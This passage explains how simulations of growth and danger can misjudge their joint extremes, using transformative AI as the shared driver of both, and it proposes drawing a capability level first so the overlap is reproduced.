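Simulations avoid listing every branch. An analyst chooses a range for growth and a range for danger, specifies how strongly they are correlated, and has a computer draw thousands of possible futures. The correlation is an assumption, so the results can look more precise than they are. A single correlation can also misrepresent the extremes. If growth and danger follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, only about 13 percent of the fastest-growing 1 percent of futures are also among the most dangerous 1 percent. If explosive growth and extreme danger both require transformative AI, the true overlap could be much larger, and those futures matter most for insurance and safety spending. Drawing a level of capability first, and then drawing growth and danger for that level, reproduces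 the overlap without a separate guess about correlation. The analyst still has to guess how dangerous each level is, and should repeat the simulation with other guesses to see whether the decision changes.
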